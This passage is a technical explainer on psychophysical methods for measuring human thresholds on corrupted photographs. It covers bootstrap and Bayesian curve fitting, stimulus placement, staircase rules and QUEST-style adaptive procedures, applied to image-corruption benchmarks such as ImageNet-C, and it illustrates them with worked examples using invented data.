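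### Bootstrap intervals

A fitted threshold is of little use without an estimate of its uncertainty. Wichmann and Hill, in the second part of their work, recommend the parametric bootstrap, which simulates the experiment on a computer. The program treats the fitted curve as the true one and generates new answers at the same strengths, with the same number of trials at each. It then fits a curve to these answers and records the threshold. The middle 95% of the thresholds from a thousand or more simulations form a 95% confidence interval, usually after a correction for bias and skew.

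The bootstrap's weak point is its assumption that the fitted curve is close enough to the true one for the simulated scatter to be realistic. To test this assumption, Wichmann and Hill repeat the simulation from eight neighbouring combinations of α and β and report the widest of the nine intervals. They also point out that simulated repetitions can't replace real ones. A bootstrap measures the scatter due to a limited number of trials, but not the difference in performance between a rested observer and a tired one.

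For the invented experiment, the usual large-sample formula gives the threshold a standard error of about 0.023 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.29. Wichmann and Hill would not trust this formula in a real experiment with so few strengths, but it gives the order of magnitude. The top of the interval is 1.44 times the bottom, which is also the ratio between the noise strengths of ImageNet-C's levels 4 and 3. Thus, 300 trials with one observer locate the threshold to within about one severity level. Halving the interval would take about four times as many trials.

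### Where to put the strengths

According to Wichmann and Hill, a typical experiment has 4 to 10 strengths with 20 to 100 trials at each. The placement of the strengths can matter as much as the number of trials. Wichmann and Hill simulated two-choice experiments to compare seven ways of placing six strengths. The two worst placements had no strength at which observers were at least 95% correct. Moving a single strength in one of these placements from 75% to 95% correct narrowed the reported interval in 11 of 12 comparisons. The poor placements needed nearly 960 trials to estimate the slope as precisely as the best ones did with about 200.

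Wichmann and Hill conclude that putting most trials near the threshold is a mistake, even for someone who wants only the threshold. This depends partly on the goal. If the invented observer's threshold were known to be near 0.24, 300 trials close to that strength would locate the point of 75% observed accuracy with a standard error of about 0.015, instead of 0.023. But the experimenter doesn't know this in advance, and trials bunched in one place give almost no information about the ceiling or the slope. The poor placements in the simulations had a similar problem, since their intervals could be narrow at the true parameters but much wider when the fitted curve was slightly off.

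Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* shows what happens when none of the tested strengths brings performance near its ceiling. The guide simulates 3,000 two-choice trials, 600 at each of five signal strengths, for an observer who never lapses. Even at the easiest strength, the simulated observer is right only 85% of the time. Curves with lapse rates anywhere from 0 to 10% then fit the data about equally well, so the trials provide very little information about the lapse rate. The locations and slopes of these curves also differ.

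The signal strength that gives 75% correct answers is still well determined in this example, because all the candidate curves agree within the tested range. Such data would therefore be enough to set a benchmark threshold defined by observed accuracy, but not to estimate β reliably for comparing noise with blur.

Palamedes Toolbox recommends adding "free trials", which are so easy that almost any error must be a lapse. In a corruption experiment, clean photographs work as free trials if people can name them. The guide also suggests estimating one shared lapse rate from several conditions. A benchmark experiment could share one rate across noise, blur and fog, since lapses such as blinks should be equally frequent in all three.

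Missing the steep part of the curve is worse. If the invented observer saw only noise strengths up to 0.1, accuracy would fall from 98% to 94%, and the fit would have to extrapolate to a threshold more than twice the highest strength tested. If the experimenter jumped from 0.1 to 0.8, accuracy would fall from 94% to 10%, and a sudden drop anywhere in between would fit about as well as a gradual decline. Schütt and colleagues found this second problem in nine real data sets with only two to four blocks of trials each, where the older program often fitted a vertical step between two strengths.

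A short pilot helps guard against poorly chosen stimulus levels. For the invented observer, ImageNet-C's five noise levels would be a fairly good starting point, with accuracies from 95% down to 51%. The experimenter would also need clean photographs to find the ceiling and one or two stronger noise levels to find where the curve flattens.

### Does the curve fit?

The best-fitting curve can still be a bad description of the data. The usual measure of misfit is the deviance, which compares the fitted curve with a perfect description that simply repeats the observed accuracy at each strength:

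D = 2 (ℓ_perfect − ℓ_fitted).

A deviance of 0 means that the curve passes through every point. With six strengths and three fitted parameters, chance variation should produce a deviance of around 3. The invented counts give 0.36, and only about one real experiment in twenty would give a value that low. Wichmann and Hill warn about fits that are "too good to be true", which they have seen in published work more often than they would like. Such fits can arise when experimenters informally remove outliers or, as here, when the counts are invented.

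Judging the deviance against a standard chi-square distribution, as researchers often do, is accurate only with many trials at each strength. In one of Wichmann and Hill's simulations, with six strengths and 50 trials at each, the chi-square test accepted about 60% of the data sets that it should have rejected. In another, with 240 strengths and two trials at each, it rejected 90% of the data sets that it should have accepted. Wichmann and Hill recommend simulating about 10,000 experiments from the fitted curve and checking where the deviance of the real data falls among the simulated deviances.

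A poor fit can still have an acceptable deviance. Wichmann and Hill describe an experiment with ten strengths and 50 trials at each in which the deviance was near the middle of the simulated values. But the errors of the fit had a correlation of −0.61 with the predicted accuracy, far outside the range expected from the simulations, because the Weibull curve had the wrong shape for these data. Correlating the errors with the order of the trials can also reveal learning, since a learner does worse than the average curve at the beginning and better at the end.

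### Bayesian fitting

Bounding the lapse rate already reflects the experimenter's beliefs about which values are plausible. Treutwein and Strasburger argue that every fit contains such beliefs, even if nobody states them. Fixing the lapse rate at zero implies certainty that observers never lapse, while leaving a parameter free treats absurd values as no less likely than sensible ones. They propose using a prior instead, a distribution that gives each value a weight before the data are collected. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data.

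Treutwein and Strasburger look for the peak of the posterior, while Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, use the whole distribution. No formula gives the posterior exactly, so they draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the basic version, the program starts from one combination of parameters and proposes a nearby one. It moves there if the posterior is higher. If the posterior is lower, say a third as high, it moves with a probability of one third and otherwise stays. Over many steps, the program visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The middle 90% of the sampled thresholds form a 90% interval.

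Kuss and colleagues compared bootstrap and Bayesian 90% intervals for the threshold on 1,000 simulated data sets in each of six conditions, with 90, 360 or 900 trials and lapse probabilities of 5% or 15%. A 90% interval should contain the true threshold in 90% of data sets. The bootstrap intervals contained it in 71 to 86%, depending on the condition, and the Bayesian ones in 90 to 93%. Wider intervals don't fully explain the improvement. With 360 trials and 5% lapses, the two kinds had nearly the same typical width, but the bootstrap intervals contained the true threshold in 86% of data sets and the Bayesian ones in 92%.

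This is good evidence for the Bayesian method. However, Kuss and colleagues gave both methods different prior information for the two lapse probabilities, reasoning that experimenters know roughly how careful their observers are. They say both methods are highly sensitive to this information, which someone testing anonymous online participants may not have.

Choosing a flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior that is flat for one set of parameters isn't flat for another. Kuss and colleagues show that flat priors strongly favour very steep curves in one common way of writing the logistic curve. They prefer to describe a curve by its threshold and its width, the range of strengths over which most of the change happens. Both are in the units of the stimulus, so an experimenter can judge which values would be surprising. For Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.001 or a width of 50 would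 clearly be surprising.

### Answers that vary more than they should

The fits so far assume that answers at a given strength are independent and equally likely to be correct. But observers get tired, lose concentration and improve with practice, so their accuracy at a fixed strength drifts, and the counts vary more than the binomial distribution predicts. This overdispersion makes ordinary intervals too narrow.

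Schütt and colleagues deal with it by adding a fifth parameter, η, to the four that describe the curve. In their beta-binomial model, each block of trials has its own probability of a correct answer, drawn at random from a beta distribution whose mean is the value on the psychometric function. The size of η, between 0 and 1, determines how much this probability varies between blocks. In a block of n trials, the variance of the observed accuracy is

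1 + (n − 1)η²

times the binomial variance. With η = 0 the model reduces to the ordinary one. With η = 0.2 and 50 trials, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.04 = 2.96, so the 50 trials carry only as much information as 17 independent ones. Even an endless block would be worth no more than 25, because adding trials to a block doesn't average out the luck of that block.

In simulations with η = 0.2, the model's 95% intervals contained the true threshold or width 92 to 97% of the time. With η = 0.5, coverage for the threshold dropped to about 80%, but this is an extreme case, since none of the 489 real data sets on which Schütt and colleagues compared the two programs had an η above 0.35. Most of the data sets that had passed the deviance test showed practically no overdispersion under the new model, so allowing for it made little difference to them. Data sets that the older approach would have rejected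 got wider intervals instead, which is more useful to an experimenter who has already paid the observers, although η does not identify what caused the extra scatter.

The program also avoids the hand-tuning that Markov chain sampling requires, because it calculates the posterior on a grid of parameter values. It derives its default priors for threshold and width from the tested strengths. These defaults assume that the strengths cover the part of the curve where performance changes, so badly placed strengths can distort both the prior and the fit.

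Schütt and colleagues recommend collecting many trials at a few strengths rather than a few trials at many, and mixing the strengths at random. In the simulations, mixing reduced the damage from drifting attention and from dependence between successive answers. An older school of psychophysics preferred to present each strength in its own block, which gives lower and more repeatable thresholds with very experienced observers. For the analysis, Schütt and colleagues advise pooling all trials at one strength from one session, unless performance may have changed systematically. They mention natural images as an exception to pooling, since some pictures can make the task much harder than others.

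That exception applies to every corruption benchmark. If each trial shows a new, randomly drawn photograph, the average accuracy includes both hard and easy pictures, and the counts remain binomial. But if the experimenter shows each of ten photographs to five people, the 50 answers depend heavily on which ten were chosen.

### Naming objects in 16 categories

The invented observer's task comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which reports 82,880 human answers from 12 experiments on damaged photographs. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog among its 1,000 categories, but most people would just say "dog". The experimenters grouped a subset of the ImageNet categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car, chair and bottle, to make the comparison between people and image classifiers fair.

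Observers in a laboratory saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The short exposure and the noise pattern were meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which the tested networks lacked. Each experiment had five or six participants, except for one comparison of colour with greyscale, which had three.

Seven of the experiments used eight levels: uniform noise, blurring, removal of coarse detail, reduced contrast (from 100% to 1%) and three versions of a distortion called eidolon. Phase noise, which scrambles the positions of the patterns that make up an image, had seven levels, and rotation had four. The other three experiments compared only two versions of the photographs. The average experiment had about 6,900 trials, or 1,150 to 1,400 per observer. If an eight-level experiment of average size divided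 its trials evenly, each observer gave around 145 to 170 answers per level, about three times as many as in the invented example.

People were more accurate than the three tested networks on everything except minor colour changes. Their lead was small for low contrast and phase noise, and larger for uniform noise, blur and the eidolon distortions. The published plots show accuracy at each level, with bars for the full range across observers, but no fitted curves or thresholds. The data are public and well suited to curve fitting, because the levels range from undamaged or nearly undamaged photographs to ones for which most answers are wrong.

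A benchmark maker still couldn't copy the noise strengths into ImageNet-C, because Geirhos and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.17, slightly below ImageNet-C's level 3. But relative to a photograph with 30% of its contrast, it is as strong as noise with a standard deviation of 0.58 on the original, well beyond level 5. People with more than a fifth of a second to look would probably also tolerate more corruption, which would shift the thresholds.

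Geirhos and colleagues deliberately tested people in a laboratory because crowdsourcing gives experimenters little control over screens, viewing angles, exposure times and attention. The drawback is that each experiment had only five or six people, so the data are much better suited to measuring how accuracy falls with corruption strength than how people differ.

### Detecting damage in 1,500 choices

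Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, used the method to measure a detection threshold. They were testing image quality metrics, which are formulas and neural networks that predict how different two pictures look to people. These metrics give a distance above zero for any change, however small, so they needed to know how large the distance must be before people see a difference.

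The experimenters took distorted pictures from TID2013, a database in which people have already rated how bad many kinds of distortion look. They used these ratings as the measure of corruption strength, rescaled to run from 0 for an invisible distortion to 1 for the worst in the database, and chose 20 strengths on this scale. On each trial, the observer saw an original and its distorted copy and had to pick the distorted one. Each of the five observers made 15 choices at each strength, for a total of 1,500.

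The fitted curve was a logistic one that rises from 50% to 100%:

p(D) = 1/2 + 1/(2(1 + e^(−k(D − D_τ)))).

Here D is the strength on the rating scale and k sets the slope. At D = D_τ the exponential equals 1 and p is 75%, so D_τ is the detection threshold. It was 0.44, with an uncertainty of 0.05. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues note that the ratings rise quickly at low physical intensities and then level off, so 0.44 on the rating scale is probably much less than half of the physical range. A benchmark maker would have to translate this threshold into a noise or blur setting, so the same researchers used ImageNet photographs to measure separate thresholds in physical units for rotation, shifting, scaling and colour changes.

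Combining all five observers gives 75 choices at each strength, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A single curve fitted to the combined data hides any differences between observers. If their thresholds differ, the combined curve is shallower than a typical individual's.

The formula fixes the ceiling at 100%, the same assumption that distorted the slope in Wichmann and Hill's example. If the observers lapsed on even 1% of trials, the 750 choices at the ten easy strengths would include seven or eight errors that the formula could fit only with a shallower curve. The threshold of 0.44 is probably not far off, since lapses affect thresholds much less than slopes, but the fitted k is less reliable.

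## Staircase procedures

With the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter has to guess where the threshold lies before testing anyone. An adaptive procedure sets each trial's corruption strength using the observer's earlier responses, which concentrates the trials near the threshold. King-Smith and colleagues (1994) explain why trials there are usually the most informative. If an observer is always right at some strength, the threshold must be higher, but it could be a little or a lot higher, whereas if the observer is right about half the time, the threshold must be close.

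A staircase is the simplest adaptive procedure, because each step depends only on the last answer or the last few. (QUEST and its successors use all of them.) Cornsweet (1962), in *The staircase-method in psychophysics*, describes a basic version for hearing, in which the experimenter makes a click quieter whenever the observer hears it and louder whenever the observer doesn't. For image corruption, the procedure is:

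1. Start at a strength at which the photographs are easy to name.
2. After a correct answer, increase the strength by a fixed step.
3. After a wrong answer, decrease it by a step.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals, which are trials where the direction of change switches.
5. Average the strengths at the last few reversals.

### A run of twelve trials

In this invented run, the noise strength starts at 0.25 and changes in steps of 0.05. The run ends at the sixth reversal. In *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, Levitt (1971) recommends a minimum of six to eight reversals.

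| Trial | Noise strength c | Answer | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | correct | |
| 2 | 0.30 | correct | |
| 3 | 0.35 | correct | |
| 4 | 0.40 | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | 0.35 | correct | 2 |
| 6 | 0.40 | correct | |
| 7 | 0.45 | wrong | 3 |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong | |
| 9 | 0.35 | correct | 4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 5 |
| 11 | 0.35 | wrong | |
| 12 | 0.30 | correct | 6 |

The first two reversals depend heavily on the starting point, so the experimenter discards them. The other four, at 0.45, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30, average 0.375, slightly below the observer's true 50% threshold of 0.387.

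An estimate this close is partly luck. Even if all twelve trials had been exactly at the threshold, the standard error would be about 0.09, and getting it down to 0.02 would take more than 200 trials. A staircase places trials well without advance knowledge of the threshold, but it can't remove the randomness in people's answers.

### Where each rule settles

A staircase settles around the strength at which its upward and downward movements balance. In the simple version the steps are equal, so they balance where correct and wrong answers are equally likely (p = 0.5).

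This works when the observer chooses from 16 names, because strong noise then produces mostly wrong answers, which bring the strength back down. With two possible answers, accuracy never falls below 50%. At c = 0.387, a two-answer version of the invented observer would still be right 73% of the time, so the staircase would keep rising. Once the noise has destroyed the picture, correct and wrong answers are equally common, and the strength wanders up and down without settling. A two-answer task, such as choosing which of two copies is corrupted, therefore needs a rule that settles at a higher accuracy.

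Levitt describes a family of such rules, known as transformed staircases. One of them strengthens the corruption only after two correct answers in a row at the same strength, which has probability p². It weakens the corruption after an error on either trial, which has probability 1 − p². The two probabilities are equal when p² = 0.5, so p = 70.7%. If the rule requires three correct answers in a row, the condition is p³ = 0.5, so p = 79.4%.

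No rule of this kind settles at 75%, the usual criterion for a two-answer task. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, solves this by making the steps unequal. The corruption changes after every answer, by a strengthening step s if the answer is correct and by a weakening step w if it is wrong. On average the changes cancel when

p × s = (1 − p) × w.

For p = 0.75 this gives w = 3s, so the weakening step is three times the strengthening step. The ratio can be set to target any other accuracy, such as 1.5 for 60% or 9 for 90%.

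| Strengthen after | Steps | Balance condition | Accuracy | Invented observer's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 correct answer | equal | p = 0.5 | 50% | 0.387 |
| 2 correct in a row | equal | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% | 0.267 |
| 1 correct answer | weakening step 3 times as large | p = 3(1 − p) | 75% | 0.242 |
| 3 correct in a row | equal | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% | 0.214 |
| 4 correct in a row | equal | p⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% | 0.182 |

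Choosing a staircase rule therefore also means choosing a threshold criterion. For this observer, the five rules lead to noise strengths ranging from about level 3 to just beyond level 5 in ImageNet-C.

Kaernbach also argues that transformed rules waste information. The three-correct rule treats two correct answers followed by an error the same as an immediate error, whereas the weighted rule also counts the two correct answers. In simulations of a two-answer task, with 10,000 runs per condition, the weighted rule needed about 10% fewer trials than the two-correct rule for the same precision. Kaernbach considers the method's simplicity more important than this small gain.

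The first equation in Kaernbach's 1991 paper on the weighted rule swaps the two step sizes. The rule stated in words after it is correct and is the version to program. Kaernbach confirmed the misprint in a 2009 message to a mailing list for hearing researchers.

### Small steps, large steps and bias

Small steps can bias the estimate if the run starts far from the threshold. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) simulated a two-answer task with a true threshold at a signal level of 10. Each run started at 30 and followed the two-correct rule, with steps of 1 decibel (about 12%). The average estimate was 16.8 for runs with 10 reversals, 14.1 with 20 and 10.6 with 100. Doubling the step size lowered the averages for 10 and 20 reversals to 14.2 and 12.0, but individual estimates varied slightly more.

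The bias also depended on the slope of the curve, which is more worrying for comparing corruptions. With 20 reversals and the same true threshold of 10, the average estimate was 19.3 for a shallow curve and 10.2 for a steep one. Staircases for fog and blur that both start with nearly clean photographs could therefore give different thresholds even if people tolerate the two equally well, and the corruption with the shallower curve would look harder than it is.

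Large steps cause a different bias. In *Adaptive psychophysical procedures and imbalance in the psychometric function*, Saberi and Green (1996) point out that a staircase should return equally readily from either side of its balance point. It does so close to that point, but further away the two tendencies usually differ because the psychometric function isn't symmetrical. The staircase then spends more time on one side, which shifts the average. Saberi and Green compared six curves that an experiment could hardly distinguish and found that the imbalance differed considerably among them. In their simulations, the bias was largest for large steps and the two-correct rule, and longer runs didn't remove it.

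This happens to the invented observer under the weighted 75% rule. Suppose the program multiplies the noise strength by 1.19 after a correct answer and divides it by 1.68, the cube of that factor, after an error. Over a very long run, the observer scores exactly 75%, because otherwise the strength would keep drifting. But the geometric mean of the strengths shown is 0.214, below the 75% threshold of 0.242, and at 0.214 the observer is right 79% of the time. In this region, accuracy falls more steeply as the noise gets stronger, so trials above the threshold lower the average score more than equally distant trials below it raise it. The staircase therefore spends more time at weaker noise. With factors of 1.09 and 1.30, the bias shrinks from 11% to about 6%.

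*Forced-choice staircases with fixed step sizes* (García-Pérez, 1998) analyses this problem for long and short runs. The accuracy at which a fixed-step staircase settles depends on the step sizes and on how they compare with the spread of the psychometric function. The percentages in the table above are therefore exact only in the limit of very small steps.

The usual compromise is to start with large steps and then reduce them. Levitt warns that a first step half the best size can lose nearly all the efficiency, while one twice the best size loses only about 25%. Kaernbach's 2009 message describes a routine that halves the step after the second reversal and again after the fourth, then averages all the later strengths, not just those at reversals. In theory the steps could keep shrinking after that, but real observers' performance fluctuates, and very small steps can't track the changes.

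Another kind of staircase, called stochastic approximation, shrinks its steps throughout the run. *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* reports simulations in which an accelerated version was accurate for both shallow and steep curves, provided it began with a clearly visible signal and a large step. It also outperformed fixed-step staircases. Experimenters who don't trust an average can instead fit a psychometric function to the observer's responses, as they would with constant stimuli.

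The stopping rule also affects how many trials a staircase takes. Saberi and Green found that the two-correct rule produces about one reversal every three trials and the three-correct rule about one every four. By their formula, 20 reversals take about 63 trials with the two-correct rule and 84 with the three-correct rule. Simulations by Witton and colleagues averaged 67 and 146 trials, so the two sources agree closely only for the two-correct rule. An experimenter with a fixed number of trials would do better to simulate the planned staircase than to rely on either source's figures.

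### Lapses and predictable sequences

A lapse does the most damage early in a run. Suppose the invented observer starts at c = 0.06 with the weighted rule, a strengthening step of 0.02 and a weakening step of 0.06. The first answer is correct, which raises the strength to 0.08, but on the second trial the observer presses the wrong key. The strength drops to 0.02, and the observer needs three correct answers to return to 0.08. The lapse also creates two reversals, at 0.08 and 0.02. If four later reversals average 0.242, all six average 0.178, which would put the threshold at ImageNet-C's level 3 instead of between levels 3 and 4. Discarding the first reversals removes this error, but not one from a lapse later in the run.

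Frequent lapses raise the threshold estimate even when no single lapse is disastrous. In simulations by Witton and colleagues with 20 reversals, the average estimate rose from 14.1 to 15.3 when observers guessed blindly on 5% of trials, and to 16.5 when they did so on 10%. If careful observers were compared with observers who lapsed on 10% of trials, groups of only 15 people would be enough to produce a statistically significant difference in threshold where none exists. This matters for a benchmark that compares laboratory observers with online participants. Lapses are hard to detect from the staircase data because the procedure rarely shows the easy images on which they are recognisable. Witton and colleagues discuss adding "catch trials", which are like the free trials used with constant stimuli and don't affect the staircase, but they caution that an easy trial in a difficult sequence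 may attract unusual attention.

Observers can also work out how the staircase operates. Cornsweet notes that in a yes/no task they could close their eyes and still produce plausible data by saying "yes" and "no" in a suitable pattern. They could do the same if they only had to say whether a photograph looked corrupted. This wouldn't work in a naming task, because observers can't choose to answer correctly without seeing the picture, but they could still answer wrongly on purpose to get easier pictures.

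Cornsweet's remedy is to run two staircases at once, starting at different strengths, and choose at random which one supplies the next trial. This prevents observers from steering the sequence. If the two staircases reach the same strength, one from above and one from below, the starting points probably didn't determine the result. A benchmark experiment could also mix staircases for noise, blur and fog, so that tiredness affects all three about equally.

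Interleaving can also show whether one answer influences the next. Levitt suggests running two identical staircases, one only after positive responses and the other only after negative ones. If responses are independent, both should give the same threshold. In data from one person listening for a faint tone, the two 50% points differed by roughly 1 decibel.

### Floors, whole numbers and uneven corruptions

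According to Levitt, the only essential assumption of a staircase is that performance changes in a consistent direction with the strength of the stimulus. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, Treutwein's (1995) review of the field, also covers only stimuli that vary along a single continuous scale. Image corruptions can violate Levitt's assumption, and they can also vary in discrete steps or along more than one scale.

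Corruption strength can't go below zero. If the invented observer's staircase adds 0.10 after a correct answer and subtracts 0.30 after an error, an error at 0.20 would put the next trial at −0.10, so the program shows a clean photograph instead. In a long run, 13% of the trials would use clean photographs, and overall accuracy would be 73% instead of 75%. Smaller steps largely avoid the problem, and multiplying and dividing the strength, rather than adding and subtracting, keeps it above zero. Neither change helps an observer who names fewer than 75% of the clean photographs correctly. That observer has no 75% threshold, so the staircase ends up at or near zero.

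Some corruption settings, such as JPEG quality, must be whole numbers. If accuracy is 85% at one setting and 60% at the next, no setting gives 75%, and the staircase hops around the gap. Where accuracy changes more gradually, the difficulty is only that unequal steps may be too coarse. Kaernbach discusses an earlier method, by Tyler and Gorea, that handles this case. After an error, the program weakens the corruption by one setting, but after a correct answer it strengthens it by one setting only a third of the time, at random. The balance condition is p/3 = 1 − p, which again gives 75%. (Tyler and Gorea thought their rule settled at 79%.)

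The hardest case is a corruption that doesn't get steadily worse as its strength setting increases. ImageNet-C's snow may be an example, because its magnification goes up and down between levels. Suppose accuracy falls below 75%, recovers to 80% at a higher setting and then falls again. A staircase can settle at either of the two points where accuracy falls through 75%, and the starting strength may decide which. At the point between them, where accuracy rises through 75%, the staircase rule moves the strength away.

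### HYPE and the 75% point

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) used a staircase in *HYPE* to measure how long people must see a picture to tell whether it is a real photograph or the output of a generative model. For each model, 30 online evaluators each saw three blocks of 150 images, half of them real. Exposure began at 500 milliseconds and could vary between 100 and 1,000. Longer exposure makes the task easier, so the staircase shortened it after correct answers and lengthened it after errors. The score was the most frequent exposure time in each block, averaged over blocks and evaluators.

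Zhou and colleagues write that exposure went up in steps of 10 milliseconds and down in steps of 30, using a "3-up/1-down" approach that in theory leads to 75% accuracy. These steps don't satisfy the balance condition at 75%. If exposure changed after every answer, the staircase would settle at p = 25%, where 30p = 10(1 − p). If shortening required three correct answers in a row, it would settle at 63%, where 30p³ = 10(1 − p³). The usual three-correct rule, with equal steps, gives 79.4%. To get 75%, the experimenters would have had to swap the steps, adding 30 milliseconds after each error and subtracting 10 after each correct answer.

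The simplest explanation would be that the text has the two numbers reversed, like the equation in Kaernbach's paper. The results rule out the 25% version fairly clearly. Someone guessing blindly in a real-or-fake task would be right half the time, so under that version exposure would fall from 500 milliseconds to the minimum in about 40 trials. Yet StyleGAN, the best model on one set of faces, scored 439 milliseconds. The results don't clearly support the 75% version either. A separate group with unlimited time classified only 49% of the images in the StyleGAN test correctly, so 75% in under half a second would be surprising, although the timed group was told after each answer whether it was right. The 63% version fits these figures better, but they don't establish which rule the program used.

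The ranking of the models may still hold despite this uncertainty, since all of them went through the same procedure. The exposure times are harder to interpret, because the accuracy they represent is unknown. HYPE's staircase also couldn't separate two older models, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, because their fakes were so obvious that exposure quickly fell to the minimum of 100 milliseconds for both. The test without a time limit did separate them, with error rates of 10.0% for BEGAN and 3.8% for WGAN-GP, and it took each evaluator ten minutes instead of an hour.

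## QUEST and later Bayesian procedures

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all the observer's answers by keeping a list of possible thresholds, each with a probability, and revising the probabilities after every trial. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, explain the procedure for signals that people try to see. For image corruption it looks like this:

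1. Before the first trial, the experimenter decides how probable each threshold is. Watson and Pelli used a normal distribution over the logarithm of the threshold as this prior.
2. The experimenter also fixes the shape of the psychometric function (γ, λ and β), so only its position is unknown.
3. The program shows a photograph at the most probable threshold, the peak or mode of the distribution.
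4. After the answer, the program applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each threshold by the chance that an observer with that threshold would have answered this way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new probabilities.
6. The run ends after a fixed number of trials or once the likely thresholds lie close enough together.

The procedure rests on three assumptions: the psychometric function has the same shape under all conditions when plotted against log strength, the observer's threshold stays the same across trials, and the answers are independent of one another. All three are doubtful when people name photographs. For instance, observers tire and learn, and some photographs remain recognizable under far more noise than others.

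### Two updates on a grid of five thresholds

Suppose the program considers only five possible 75% thresholds for the invented observer: 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, each √2 times the last. (Watson and Pelli used steps of 0.05 log units, about 12%.) The experimenter's best guess is 0.14, and the assumed γ, λ and β happen to be right. An observer with threshold T then names a photograph with noise c correctly with probability

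p = 0.0625 + 0.9175 × exp(−0.2886 × (c/T)²).

The first trial uses noise of 0.14, the peak of the prior, and the observer answers correctly. If the threshold were 0.20, the chance of a correct answer would be 0.857. Multiplying this by the prior probability of 0.28 gives 0.240. The products for all five possible thresholds add up to 0.802, so the new probability of a threshold of 0.20 is 0.240/0.802, or 30%. This is now the highest of the five, so the second trial uses noise of 0.20. The observer gets it wrong, so the program multiplies each threshold's probability by the chance of a wrong answer at that threshold.

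| Possible threshold | Prior | Chance of a correct answer at 0.14 | After the correct answer | Chance of a wrong answer at 0.20 | After the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 15% | 58% | 11% | 65% | 23% |
| 0.14 | 30% | 75% | 28% | 42% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 28% | 86% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.28 | 17% | 92% | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| 0.40 | 10% | 95% | 12% | 8% | 3% |

The peak is back at 0.14. The error changed the probabilities much more than the correct answer did, because a correct answer at 0.14 was likely under all five thresholds. The error was also bad luck, since the invented observer, whose true threshold is 0.242, names 82% of photographs correctly at this strength. Later answers would probably move the distribution back toward higher thresholds.

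### Why the peak is a poor place to test

King-Smith and colleagues kept the Bayesian updating and compared different ways of choosing the next strength. They simulated runs of up to 20 trials by working through every possible sequence of answers, more than a million for 20 trials.

Testing at the mean of the distribution worked better than testing at its peak. In a yes/no task, the typical error after eight trials was 0.110 log units (a factor of 1.29) with the mean and 0.152 log units (a factor of 1.42) with the peak. In a two-choice task, 11 trials at the mean located the threshold more accurately than 20 at the peak. King-Smith and colleagues gave the name ZEST (Zippy Estimation by Sequential Testing) to the version that uses the mean.

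Their minimum-variance method did slightly better still. For each strength it could show next, the program calculates the distributions that would follow a correct and a wrong answer. It averages their variances, weighted by how likely each answer is, and picks the strength with the smallest average. Over 20 trials, this saved about two trials compared with ZEST in the yes/no task and less than one in the two-choice task. Planning two trials ahead hardly helped. In theory the program could plan to the end of the experiment, a version King-Smith and colleagues suggest calling BEST (Behemothic Estimation by Sequential Testing), but each further trial of planning would at least triple the computing time.

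Using the peak worked so badly partly because their prior was lopsided. They based it on 18,944 thresholds from their own laboratory, and its peak was close to its steep edge, where a single answer rules out few candidate thresholds. The gap between peak and mean would probably be smaller with a symmetrical prior.

The prior also tends to pull the final estimate of an unusually high or low threshold toward more typical values. A benchmark maker who based a prior on noise and then used it for fog could therefore make the two corruptions look more alike than they are. However, this effect fades quickly. When King-Smith and colleagues used a prior that was wrong by a factor of ten in a yes/no task, they typically needed less than one extra trial to reach the same accuracy.

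### The most informative accuracy

Even the mean of the distribution isn't necessarily the best place to test, because the strength with the wanted accuracy may not be the most informative one. If all N trials use one strength and the slope is known, the estimated log threshold has a variance of about K/N, where

K = p(1 − p) / (dp/dx)²

and x is the logarithm of the strength. The numerator measures how random the answers are, and the denominator how quickly accuracy changes with strength. Researchers call K the "sweat factor", since it determines how much work a given precision takes. In the setting of King-Smith and colleagues, K is smallest at 78% "yes" answers in a yes/no task and at 90% correct in a two-choice task. The two-choice figure is higher because lucky guesses make answers near 50% correct nearly worthless.

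These figures are for curves that rise with the strength of a signal, and they don't carry over to corruption. The Weibull curve is lopsided: on a logarithmic axis, the rising version is steepest 63% of the way from floor to ceiling, and the falling version only 37% of the way up. For the falling curve, with u = (c/α)^β, K is proportional to

p(1 − p) / (u e^(−u))².

With the invented observer's γ and λ, this is smallest at u = 1.27, where accuracy is 32%. Changing β multiplies K by a constant, so the best accuracy to test at is the same for every slope. The next table shows how many trials the experimenter would need at other strengths to locate the curve equally precisely.

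| Accuracy with 16 names | Noise strength | Trials needed, relative to the best strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.136 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 0.242 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.387 | 1.2 |
| 32% | 0.507 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.690 | 1.5 |

An experimenter measuring the 75% threshold would thus save more than half the trials by showing photographs that the observer usually gets wrong. Observers may find that discouraging, and the formula does not include this effect. With two possible names instead of 16, trials would be most informative at the corruption strength that gives 71% accuracy, but the experimenter would still need 3.4 times as many as at the best strength for 16 names.

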